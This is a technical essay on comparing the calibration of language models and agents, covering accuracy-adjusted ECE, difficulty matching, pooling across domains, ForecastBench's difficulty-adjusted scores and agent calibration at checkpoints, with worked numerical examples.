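| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.7% | 20.6% | 27.6% | 40.0% | 18.6% |

The larger model clearly leads on the raw score. Its lead disappears on the questions where both models had the same outcome, and the smaller model is 7 points ahead after reweighting. The larger model leads again when both models rate the same answers.

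For ECE, the instance-aligned and distribution-aligned views agreed in 79% of cases on whether the ranking had reversed. The candidate-aligned view differed from them more often, partly because it measures a different skill. In that view, up to half of the answers a model rates may be the other model's, and Kim and Kang found that models tend to favour their own wrong answers.

### ACE and two calibrated models

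A method that isolates calibration should give a tie between two perfectly calibrated models. ACE doesn't always do so, as an invented example shows. The example and its calculations are not from Yang and colleagues' paper.

Models A and B answer the same 100 questions. A always states a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 questions right. B always states a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right, all of them among the 80 that A got right. Both models have a raw ECE of zero.

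Reweighting A to 60% accuracy gives each right answer a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. A's 80 right answers then count as 60, and its 20 wrong answers count as 40. A's stated confidence is still 0.8, so its ECE is 0.2.

The instance-aligned view keeps the 60 questions both models got right and the 20 both got wrong. Both models are 75% accurate on these questions. A is overconfident by 0.05, and B is underconfident by 0.15.

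| View | Accuracy | A's ECE | B's ECE | Apparently better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 80% and 60% | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Distribution-aligned | 60% | 0.20 | 0 | B |
| Instance-aligned | 75% | 0.05 | 0.15 | A |

The two views disagree because matching on outcomes changes what each model's confidence should have been. At any confidence level, the odds that an answer is right are

a/(1 − a) × (share of right answers at that level / share of wrong answers at that level)

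Reweighting changes only the first factor. Lowering A's accuracy from 80% to 60% reduces it from 4 to 1.5. A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, but A's reweighted answers have odds of 1.5 to 1, so A should now say 0.6. Reweighting effectively creates a less accurate version of A with the same confidence. This assumes, as Yang and colleagues state, that a model's confidence on right answers and on wrong answers would stay comparable if its accuracy changed. A calibrated model that recognised it was facing harder questions would violate that assumption by lowering its confidence.

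The ranking also depends on the target accuracy. ACE lowers the more accurate model to the other's level. If we instead raised B's accuracy to 80%, B would have an ECE of 0.2 and A would have an ECE of zero, so the ranking would flip. If we adjusted both to 70%, they would tie at 0.1.

The same effect can account for much of the change in a real comparison. A model that answered 71.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and always gave 71.7% as its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its results to 41.4% accuracy would give it an ECE of 30.3%, almost as high as Qwen2.5-7B's 32.8%. Qwen2.5-72B was overconfident even before the adjustment, so reweighting doesn't explain all of its 40.0% ECE, but Qwen2.5-7B's lower ECE is weak evidence that its confidence is a better guide to whether its answers are correct.

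Statisticians call a version of this problem the forecaster's dilemma. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated one forecaster who used the available information as well as possible and another who added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, their mean squared errors were 0.67 and 6.96. On the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the second forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Lerch and colleagues note that grouping the cases by forecast avoids the problem, because an ideal forecast is still unbiased within each group. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise finds that simply sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation, and recommends grouping them by the stated prediction.

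Yang and colleagues recommend the distribution-aligned view as the default because it uses every question, the instance-aligned view as a check, and the candidate-aligned view as a diagnostic. They argue that a conclusion is stable if the views agree, and that any disagreement shows which kind of matching the conclusion depends on. They also intend ACE to accompany raw scores, not replace them. In the example with A and B, a reader who followed this advice would see that the views conflict and would not name a winner.

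Agreement between the views is less reassuring than it seems, because two of them match on outcomes and can make the same mistake. Suppose A always says 0.5 and is right on 50 of 100 questions, while B always says 0.3 and is right on only 30, all of them among A's 50. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting gives A an ECE of 0.2 and B an ECE of zero. On the 80 questions with shared outcomes, accuracy is 37.5%, so A's ECE is 0.125 and B's is 0.075. B looks better calibrated in both views, even though the two models are equally well calibrated on the full 100 questions.

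ACE's scores also apply only to the two models being compared. Ranking ten models would take 45 comparisons, and the results might not produce a single consistent order. ACE is therefore most useful for testing whether a raw ranking depends on accuracy. If ACE reverses the raw ranking of two models, that is a good reason to doubt the ranking, but not enough to put the other model first.

### Matching questions on difficulty

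Evaluators can also compare models on questions of similar difficulty. They sort the questions into groups, for example five or ten, by the difficulty score in the log, which is usually the share of other models that got the question wrong. They then compare the models within each group.

Comparing signed gaps by difficulty treats an ideal forecaster more fairly than reweighting with ACE. Suppose a model says 0.95 on 50 easy questions and 0.65 on 50 hard ones, and is right at exactly those rates. Its overall accuracy is 80%, and its signed gap is zero in both groups. If we used ACE to reweight it to 60% accuracy, its ECE would be 0.17. A model with the same accuracy in each group that always said 0.8 would also have a raw ECE of zero, but it would be underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 on the hard ones. These gaps reveal a real weakness, because the model's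 confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

The result depends on which models supply the difficulty score. Grimbly used two difficulty scores for English exam questions. The first came from the errors of up to 5,226 older models on a public leaderboard, none of which were in the study. For each model in the study, the second came from the errors of the other models in the study. The leaderboard score predicted each model's errors less well, with an average rank correlation of 0.62 against 0.74, so it may correct too little for difficulty.

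The difficulty score from similar models may overcorrect, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Seven of Grimbly's ten models were from Alibaba's Qwen family, and a question that misled all of them would look very hard. On the hardest tenth of questions by this score, accuracy was only 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and AUROC was 0.37, meaning the models were usually more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. On the hardest tenth by the leaderboard score, accuracy was 31% and AUROC was 0.54.

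The more the reference models resemble the model being tested, the closer matching questions on difficulty comes to matching them on whether that model answered correctly. Even a calibrated model can look overconfident on questions chosen because similar models got them wrong. An evaluator should therefore calculate difficulty scores twice, once from a large, varied set of models and once from models similar to those being compared, and check whether the conclusion holds with both.

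### English and African languages

In Grimbly's main comparison, seven open models answered the same exam questions in English and in 16 African languages. The AUROC of their token confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was about half as high. The models' confidence might be less informative in those languages, or the questions might be harder for them.

Removing right English answers at random until the accuracies matched left the gap almost unchanged. This is what we should expect, because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. For the same reason, ACE's reweighting would have no effect on AUROC. Choosing different English questions did change the gap. These results use the leaderboard score:

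| English questions used | African minus English AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.216 | −0.233 to −0.198 |
| Only the hardest, until accuracy matches | +0.015 | −0.039 to +0.056 |
| Same English difficulty as the African questions | −0.191 | −0.209 to −0.172 |

When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, the gap nearly disappeared. English confidence ranks answers poorly on those questions, so this doesn't show that the models' confidence would be equally informative in both languages on the same material. The difference in calibration also reversed. On all questions, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English, but it was 0.09 lower in the African languages than on the hardest English questions.

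To compare the languages at equal difficulty, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten levels by their English difficulty score, calculated AUROC for each language group within each level, and averaged the results. Between 54% and 91% of the original gap remained, depending on the difficulty score and how the levels were weighted. But the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level, so matching questions on English difficulty didn't make them equally hard. The remaining gap therefore doesn't establish that confidence itself is less informative in the African languages. Across models and difficulty levels, the AUROC gap correlated with the accuracy gap at 0.86. Where the two accuracies were close, both were near chance, and confidence ranked answers poorly in both language groups.

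So neither comparison can establish the cause. Machine-translating the African questions into English narrowed the equal-difficulty gap from 0.18 to 0.14 for eight of the models, so their ability to read the original language seems to explain some of the gap. Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw gap and the gap adjusted for difficulty, and naming the questions and difficulty score used in the adjustment.

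### Choosing a comparison

The same approach works for comparing two models that answered the same questions. The evaluator should first report the raw scores, which describe what users will experience, and then the signed gap and AUROC at each level of difficulty. If one model leads at every level, measured difficulty is unlikely to explain the lead, although the model may also be more accurate at every level. The evaluator can use ACE to check whether the raw ranking is sensitive to accuracy, and a small set of questions with known probabilities to check whether confidence changes with difficulty at all.

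| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | The questions and the elicitation protocol | Better judgement of one's own answers from higher accuracy |
| Matched on outcome (ACE's instance-aligned and distribution-aligned views) | The share of right answers | Real miscalibration from errors that the matching creates |
| Matched on difficulty score | How often other models get the questions wrong | Less informative confidence from questions that are harder for this model than for the reference models |
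| Known probabilities (LifeEval) | The true chance that each possible answer is right | Good judgement of uncertainty from memorised probabilities |

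## Comparing across domains and different sets of questions

Models can be overconfident in one subject and underconfident in another. If an evaluator pools the whole log into one score, the two errors can cancel out. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in law and 100 in mathematics, and states 70% confidence every time:

| Domain | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
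| Law | 70% | 50% | +20 points | 0.20 |
| Mathematics | 70% | 90% | −20 points | 0.20 |
| Pooled | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |

The pooled ECE is perfect, but the model's confidence is wrong by 20 points in both subjects.

If all domains use the same bins, the pooled ECE is never higher than the average of the domains' ECEs, weighted by their number of answers. In each bin, the pooled gap between confidence and accuracy is the weighted average of the domains' gaps, so gaps with opposite signs offset each other. A high pooled ECE therefore means that at least one domain is poorly calibrated, but a low one doesn't mean that every domain is well calibrated.

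### Pooling in real results

*Zuse* (Imam, 2026) presents a family of models, also called Zuse, that return a probability for each of a fixed set of options, for tasks such as sorting customer messages. Imam, who developed the models, tested them on about 20,000 questions from 11 sources in 27 European languages. The largest model had a pooled ECE of 0.016. When Imam calculated ECE within each source and averaged the results, weighted by number of questions, it was 0.035. Some of this increase is probably noise, because small samples inflate ECE. But the sources' signed gaps ranged from −7 to +9 points, which is too wide a range to be due to chance with an average of 1,800 questions per source.

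All three sizes of Zuse were overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident when judging whether sentences were grammatical. Imam had rescaled each model's confidence with a single setting, which can't correct errors in opposite directions.

The errors varied with the task rather than the language. On matching reading and topic questions in 26 languages, the largest model's signed gap varied between languages by about as much as chance would produce. An evaluator who treated each language as a domain and used the same tasks in every language would have missed the problem. These are the developer's own results, from one training run per model and on questions also used to help choose the model, so the ECEs may be too low.

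Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, average their results over six domains, including rivers, awards and political offices. Accuracy was nearly perfect in the easiest domains and much lower in the hardest, and they argue that pooling the questions would mask poor calibration in the hard domains. Every domain has 2,000 questions, so pooling would hardly change mean accuracy or confidence, but it could change AUROC, which they calculate separately in each domain.

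Pooling domains can produce a higher AUROC than the model has in any single domain. If the model in the table stated 50% on every law question and 90% on every mathematics question, its AUROC would be 0.5 in each subject but 0.74 overall. A user could infer from its confidence that the mathematics answers were more reliable, but not which mathematics answers to check.

### Weighting the domains

An evaluator who wants one number has to decide how much each domain counts. In this invented example, the choice determines which model comes first:

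| | Share of use | Model A's ECE | Model B's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 70% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Law | 20% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Medicine | 10% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Equal weights | | 0.11 | **0.08** |
| Weighted by use | | **0.067** | 0.074 |
| Worst domain | | 0.19 | **0.09** |

Weighting domains equally stops one from dominating just because it has more questions. However, each subject's total weight then depends on how the evaluator divides the domains. Splitting medicine into five specialties would give it five times as much weight as law, counted as one domain.

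Weights based on use give the best estimate of what a particular group of users will experience. A software company could reasonably choose model A, but a hospital has different needs, and a public leaderboard serves both. Weights based on use also give rare questions little influence, even if mistakes on them do the most harm.

The calibration error in the worst domain matters most if a failure in any domain is unacceptable. It is also the noisiest of the three measures, because it is the highest of several uncertain estimates. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions in each of ten domains and always states 70% confidence, its worst ECE will average about 0.09 by chance.

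For a public comparison, weighting domains equally is a sensible default if the evaluator fixes the domains in advance. The evaluator should report the signed gap and number of answers in each domain beside the average, so that readers can apply their own weights.

Weighting also matters within a domain if some questions have more entries than others. Merkle and Hartman describe a US government forecasting tournament in which teams updated their forecasts daily. The organisers averaged the daily scores for each question before averaging across questions. Otherwise, a question that stayed open for months would have counted far more than one that closed in a week.

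### Differences besides the subject

Two domains can differ in the format of their questions as well as in their subject. A model that guesses and states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated on true-or-false questions, but it is overconfident by 25 points on questions with four options. Accuracy also means different things in the two formats. One correction is

chance-corrected skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

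where the baseline is the accuracy of guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. Zuse was right on 73% of the grammar questions, which had two equally common answers, so its skill was about 0.45. On Swiss court rulings it was right 78.7% of the time, but always answering "no" would have scored 79.3%, so its skill was slightly negative. Imam also calculated how many answers users could accept automatically with no more than 5% errors. It was at most 8% for grammar and 1.5% for the court rulings.

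The number of right answers matters too, especially for sample agreement. Wang and colleagues asked questions with one, two, four or six right answers, such as naming one person who won a certain award in a given period. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Sample agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 94.7% |
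| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 92.3% |

On questions with more right answers, the model was right more often, but its sampled answers agreed less because they varied among the right ones. When confidence was measured by this agreement, the model was slightly overconfident on questions with one right answer and underconfident by 26 points on questions with six. Its stated confidence was far too high regardless of the number of right answers. A difference in calibration between domains could therefore reflect how many right answers their questions allow.

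Grading may be stricter in one domain than another. A mathematics question often has a single answer that a script can check, while the answer to a history question can have several names. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a grader because exact matching failed on variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". They also warn that some older question sets have incomplete answer keys, so a right answer missing from the key is marked wrong. Both problems make a model look more overconfident in the affected domain.

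### Contamination and knowledge cutoffs

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions and answers were in a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 50 of 100 questions and gets them all right. It gets 35 (70%) of the other 50 right, and states 85% confidence on every question. Its accuracy is 85% and its ECE is zero, but on new questions it would be overconfident by 15 points. Old, public benchmarks are more likely to be contaminated, so a model can look better calibrated in a domain with an old benchmark than in one with a new benchmark.

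Models also have different knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends. If a country changes its president after one model's cutoff and before another's, the model with the earlier cutoff may give the previous president's name with high confidence. This error matters to users, but it doesn't mean the model is worse at judging what it learned. To distinguish outdated knowledge from poor judgment, the evaluator can report results on questions about recent changes separately from results on questions whose answers were settled before the earliest cutoff.

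Questions about future events avoid contamination because nobody knows the answers yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal procedure as collecting predictions about future events and scoring them as the events resolve. The drawback is that the predictions can't be scored until then.

A quicker method is to ask about events that happened after the models' training cutoffs but before the test. KalshiBench does this with questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The results are available immediately, but they are reliable only if the developers' stated cutoffs are accurate, and a model with web access could look up the outcomes. A fixed set of questions also becomes unsuitable for newer models as they train on later data. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims, based on such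 tests, that models beat superforecasters, because many of the papers report that information about the outcomes leaked into the test.

Even a clean forecasting test covers only one kind of uncertainty. A model could be well calibrated about next month's inflation figures and still be overconfident when it recalls a chemical formula.

### Adjusting for different questions

Logs collected at different times rarely contain the same questions, but a panel of reference models can help adjust for differences in difficulty. Suppose model A has a Brier score of 0.10 on an easy set, where the panel scored 0.12, and model B has 0.18 on a hard set, where the panel scored 0.22. A's raw score is much better, but B is ahead after adjustment because it beat the panel by 0.04 and A beat it by only 0.02. B's lead is less clear in proportional terms, since A's score is 17% lower than the panel's and B's is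 18% lower. Subtracting the panel's score assumes that an improvement of 0.02 means the same on easy and hard questions.

If no single panel answered everything, a two-way fixed-effects model can estimate difficulty from the whole collection of logs:

sᵢⱼ = αᵢ + γⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is model i's Brier score on question j, αᵢ is the model's average level of error (lower is better), γⱼ is the question's difficulty, and eᵢⱼ is what remains. Software finds the α and γ values that minimize the sum of the squared remainders. Adding a constant to every γ and subtracting it from every α would leave the fit unchanged, so one value has to be fixed, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero.

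A and B can be compared without sharing any questions, as long as a chain of shared questions connects them. If C answered some of A's questions and some of B's, C links them. Without any link, we can't distinguish a better model from an easier set of questions. A weak link can also bias the comparison. If C is bad at law and B's questions are mostly about law, those questions will look harder than they are, and B will get too much credit.

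Item response theory, developed for scoring exams, also lets questions differ in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. In a common version, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, adapted the idea to probability forecasts. Their version rounds each forecast to one of six values and estimates a forecaster's ability from Brier scores, giving more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones.

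Bo and colleagues tested how much overlap their method needs by simulating 300 forecasters answering 157 questions and deleting some of the forecasts. With complete data, the correlation between estimated and true ability was 0.97. It was still 0.88 after they deleted 80% of the forecasts at random, which would leave two forecasters with only about six shared questions on average. It was 0.85 when the deletions depended on ability. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the simulated forecasts followed the same model that the researchers then fitted.

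Item response models can produce estimates even when two groups of models share no questions, because they assume a distribution of ability. The comparison between the groups then depends on that assumption, such as that both are equally able on average. Item response models also usually assume a single underlying ability, and the fixed-effects model similarly gives each model one α. Neither assumption fits a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at law. Fixed effects are easier to explain and check, so they are a good default when many models link the logs. The extra detail of an item response model is more useful when questions differ greatly in how informative they are and each has many answers.

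### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most developed example of such an adjustment for AI forecasts. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, it releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them, called dataset questions, from sources such as Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance and economic databases. One example is whether a measure of expected inflation would rise within a year. The other half, called market questions, come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example is whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

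Forecasters give the probability of "yes", so a forecast of 20% is the same as 80% confidence in "no". ForecastBench subtracts each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For dataset questions, a two-way fixed-effects model estimates the difficulty. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. The overall score gives the two types equal weight, however many questions of each type have resolved.

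The leaderboard converts the result into a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduce in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

The index gives 50 to a forecaster who always says 50% and 100 to a perfect one, but it isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. It also isn't strictly proper, though Kučinskas and colleagues first described it that way before correcting themselves. As with the Brier skill score, the incentive to misreport nearly disappears over hundreds of independent questions. The index always ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score it is computed from.

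The superforecasters' market score shows the whole calculation, using figures from Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003:

1. Subtract the difficulty: 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.
2. Add the average difficulty of all resolved market questions: −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596.
3. Convert to the index: (1 − √0.0596) × 100 = 75.6.

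The average in step 2 changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their adjusted score hadn't changed. Index values from different dates are therefore comparable only if they are recalculated with the same average.

### Current standings

When *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the benchmark, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, including entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system, the leading AI entry, combines several models with a search for current information.

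Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, where it led by 76.6 to 75.6 in August. The institute cautions that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans.

### Objections to the human comparison

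The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and newer AI systems have answered different questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that GPT-4.5, then the best model, had answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the two could be compared only through other models with overlapping questions.

*What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, also objects that AI developers now know the types and sources of the dataset questions and can train for them. The superforecasters couldn't prepare this way, and they worked under time pressure and without teams. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they updated their forecasts little. These objections concern how good superforecasters can be, while the adjustment is meant only to estimate how the 2024 group would have done on the newer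 questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that if the round repeated the old design, the same problem would return as the new results aged.

Tests on shared questions avoid the extrapolation in ForecastBench's adjustment. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.935), whereas the professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. This supports the view that the best AI systems are now close to expert humans.

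### Copying the market price

On the main leaderboard, forecasters are given a recent market price for each market question, and a model can get a good score by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

They responded by pointing to a separate Baseline leaderboard, where models get neither prices nor tools. They also noted that copying isn't the best strategy, because the prices are usually ten days old by the time forecasts are due. But the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard, and Good Judgment complained that the July post didn't mention copying.

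Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted every market price unchanged in August would have had a market index of 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. ForecastBench's own test models had a median of 51.5 when they weren't given the price and 68.1 when they were. A market score near 70 is therefore little evidence of forecasting skill.

Copying alone can't explain Cassi's 76.6, but the system could have started from the price and improved on it. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Dominus also tested 527 forecasters against the fresher price from the due date. 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus recommends marking the copier's score on the leaderboard so readers can see how much each forecaster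 adds to the price.

### Adjusted scores and calibration

Difficulty adjustment corrects an overall score, not calibration alone. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, half of which resolve "yes". C says 50% every time. D always says 0% or 100% and is right on 75% of the questions of each kind. Using Murphy's decomposition:

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Brier Index |
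|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50 |
| D | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50 |

C's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't separate likely events from unlikely ones, while D's do separate them but are overconfident by 25 points. Subtracting the questions' difficulty changes both Brier scores by the same amount, so C and D remain tied. So a system at the top of ForecastBench isn't necessarily the best calibrated.

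To compare calibration across different sets of questions, the evaluator can calculate each model's signed gap within each domain, then average them using the same domain weights for both models. Suppose A and B are both overconfident by 10 points in law and perfectly calibrated in mathematics. If 80% of A's questions and 20% of B's are about law, and the rest are about mathematics, their pooled gaps are 8 points and 2 points. With equal weights for the two subjects, both gaps are 5 points.

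The evaluator can divide each domain by difficulty in the same way, as long as both models have enough answers in every group. If A answered no mathematics questions, the evaluator cannot estimate its calibration in mathematics with any weighting and has to limit the comparison to law.

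## Comparing agents that act over many steps

An agent's calibration depends on its scaffold and budget as well as its model. The scaffold determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and how often it can retry, and the budget limits its steps, tokens or time. A fair comparison therefore specifies the whole system, for example model A in scaffold B with a file editor, a search tool and a limit of 50 steps.

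The budget matters because an agent's confidence depends on how long it assumes it can work. An agent that expects unlimited time and gives itself a 60% chance of success may look overconfident if the evaluator stops it after 20 steps. The evaluator should therefore tell every agent its limit. Agents with the same step limit can still use very different numbers of tokens. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the open model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved coding task in one scaffold, Pi, and 2.6 million in another, mini-swe-agent.

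### Separating the model from the scaffold

Many leaderboards test most models in only one scaffold, so readers can't tell which of the two produced a result. A crossed design tests every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. These signed gaps, in percentage points, are invented:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | +10 | +22 |
| Model B | +18 | +30 |

Model A is less overconfident than model B by 8 points in both scaffolds, and scaffold Y adds 12 points to both models. If a leaderboard had tested only A in Y and B in X, B would have looked better calibrated by 4 points. A scaffold's effect can also differ between models. If B's gap in scaffold Y were +15, A would be better calibrated in X and B in Y, so neither model would be better calibrated in general.

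Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, built a statistical model of this kind for success rates. It is a simple item response model in which the agent's ability is the sum of two parts:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ)))

Here θₘ is the ability of the language model, θₛ is the contribution of the scaffold and βⱼ is the difficulty of the task. If a model with an ability of 1 attempts a task of difficulty 0.5 in a scaffold that contributes 0.5, the sum is 1 and the chance of success is 73%. If the scaffold contributes −0.5 instead, the sum is 0 and the chance falls to 50%.

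To test the formula, Ge and colleagues predicted the results of combinations of model and scaffold they had left out of the data, using other runs of the same model and of the same scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 for predicting each task's average success rate. They caution that the two parts may stop being additive as developers train models alongside their own scaffolds.

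In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) added a term for the pairing of model and scaffold. Dropping it made the fit significantly worse, so the effects of model and scaffold aren't strictly additive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result (53%) with a scaffold from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o got only 26% with that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% with two others.

Bulut also shows that little of the public data comes from a crossed design, since 93 of the 111 models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard appear in only one scaffold. Bulut therefore narrowed the data to 35 runs, in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. In that subset, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the specific combination of model and scaffold for 5%. These shares are imprecise, and the scaffold's share could plausibly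 be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

How much the scaffold matters also depends on which scaffolds an evaluator compares. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. By contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites leaderboard results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 68% to 34% when the evaluators replaced SWE-agent, a scaffold for software engineering, with a generalist one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a change of 27 points for GPT-4o on simulated customer service, but each combination had only 15 tasks, so the change amounts to four tasks.

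If an evaluator runs each pairing of model and scaffold only once, a lucky result can make a model seem unusually well suited to a scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) repeats every combination to separate luck from a real match. These studies measured success rather than calibration, so a scaffold with little effect on success could still have a large effect on confidence. An evaluator can use the same design for calibration by putting a signed gap or Brier score in each cell, as in the invented table.

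### Confidence in a step and in the whole run

A trajectory is an agent's whole run at one task. At each step, an agent can state its confidence in the step it is taking or in the success of the whole run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define calibration separately for each:

- **Step-level calibration.** Of the steps to which the agent gives confidence p, a share p are right.
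- **Trajectory-level calibration.** Of the runs that reach a given checkpoint and have an estimated chance of success r there, a share r succeed. This must hold at every checkpoint separately.

Step-level calibration doesn't guarantee that the agent can estimate its chance of finishing the task. Suppose a task succeeds only if both of its steps do, and one toss of a fair coin decides both steps, which succeed on heads and fail on tails. The agent states 0.5 for each step, which is calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, 0.5 is still calibrated for each step and the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

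Multiplication works only if the second number is the chance of success given that the first step succeeded. In the first case that chance is 1, and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In general, if two steps have success rates p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have correlation ρ,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 0.5, this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which ranges from 0 to 0.5.

Lin and colleagues found such a correlation in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They counted a step as right if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.490, but the agent's actual chance of completing all 20 without a wrong step was 0.622.

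When agents are overconfident about each step, multiplying their confidences usually makes the overconfidence worse. Lin and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions. Its average confidence per question was 90% to 98%, and its accuracy was 73% to 79%. The product of its confidences was 65% to 91%, but it got all four questions right in only 29% to 42% of chains.

Agents can also recover from a wrong step, so it is simpler to ask the agent directly for the probability that the whole run will succeed. The evaluator can then score the probability stated at each checkpoint against the final outcome, without deciding which steps were right.

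### Calibration at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues tested this on 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one passage. Their agent, also based on Qwen2.5-32B, could search for a passage or submit an answer, and had at most six steps. At every step, it stated its confidence in the current action and the probability that its final answer would be right. The 300 runs produced 954 checkpoints, and 65.7% of the runs succeeded.

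To score the second number, they calculated a checkpoint ECE, which is ordinary ECE with each checkpoint as one prediction and the final result of its run as the outcome. It was 0.125. The breakdown by step shows a much larger problem:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached it | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Mean estimate | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
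| Share that succeeded | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Signed gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
| Signed gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

The agent was underconfident at the start and overconfident at the end. Over all 954 checkpoints, the mean estimate exceeded the share that succeeded by only about 0.01, because the early and late errors nearly cancel out.

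The gap grows for two reasons. Between steps 1 and 3, the agent became much more confident while the success rate barely changed. After step 3, most of the successful runs had finished, and the remaining runs were usually going badly. The agent's confidence fell, but by less than the success rate did.

Adjusting all the estimates with a single correction reduced the checkpoint ECE to 0.028, but the late overconfidence remained, as the last row shows. The first three steps supply 855 of the 954 checkpoints, so they dominate the correction. The 99 checkpoints from later steps matter most to a user deciding whether to stop a struggling agent.

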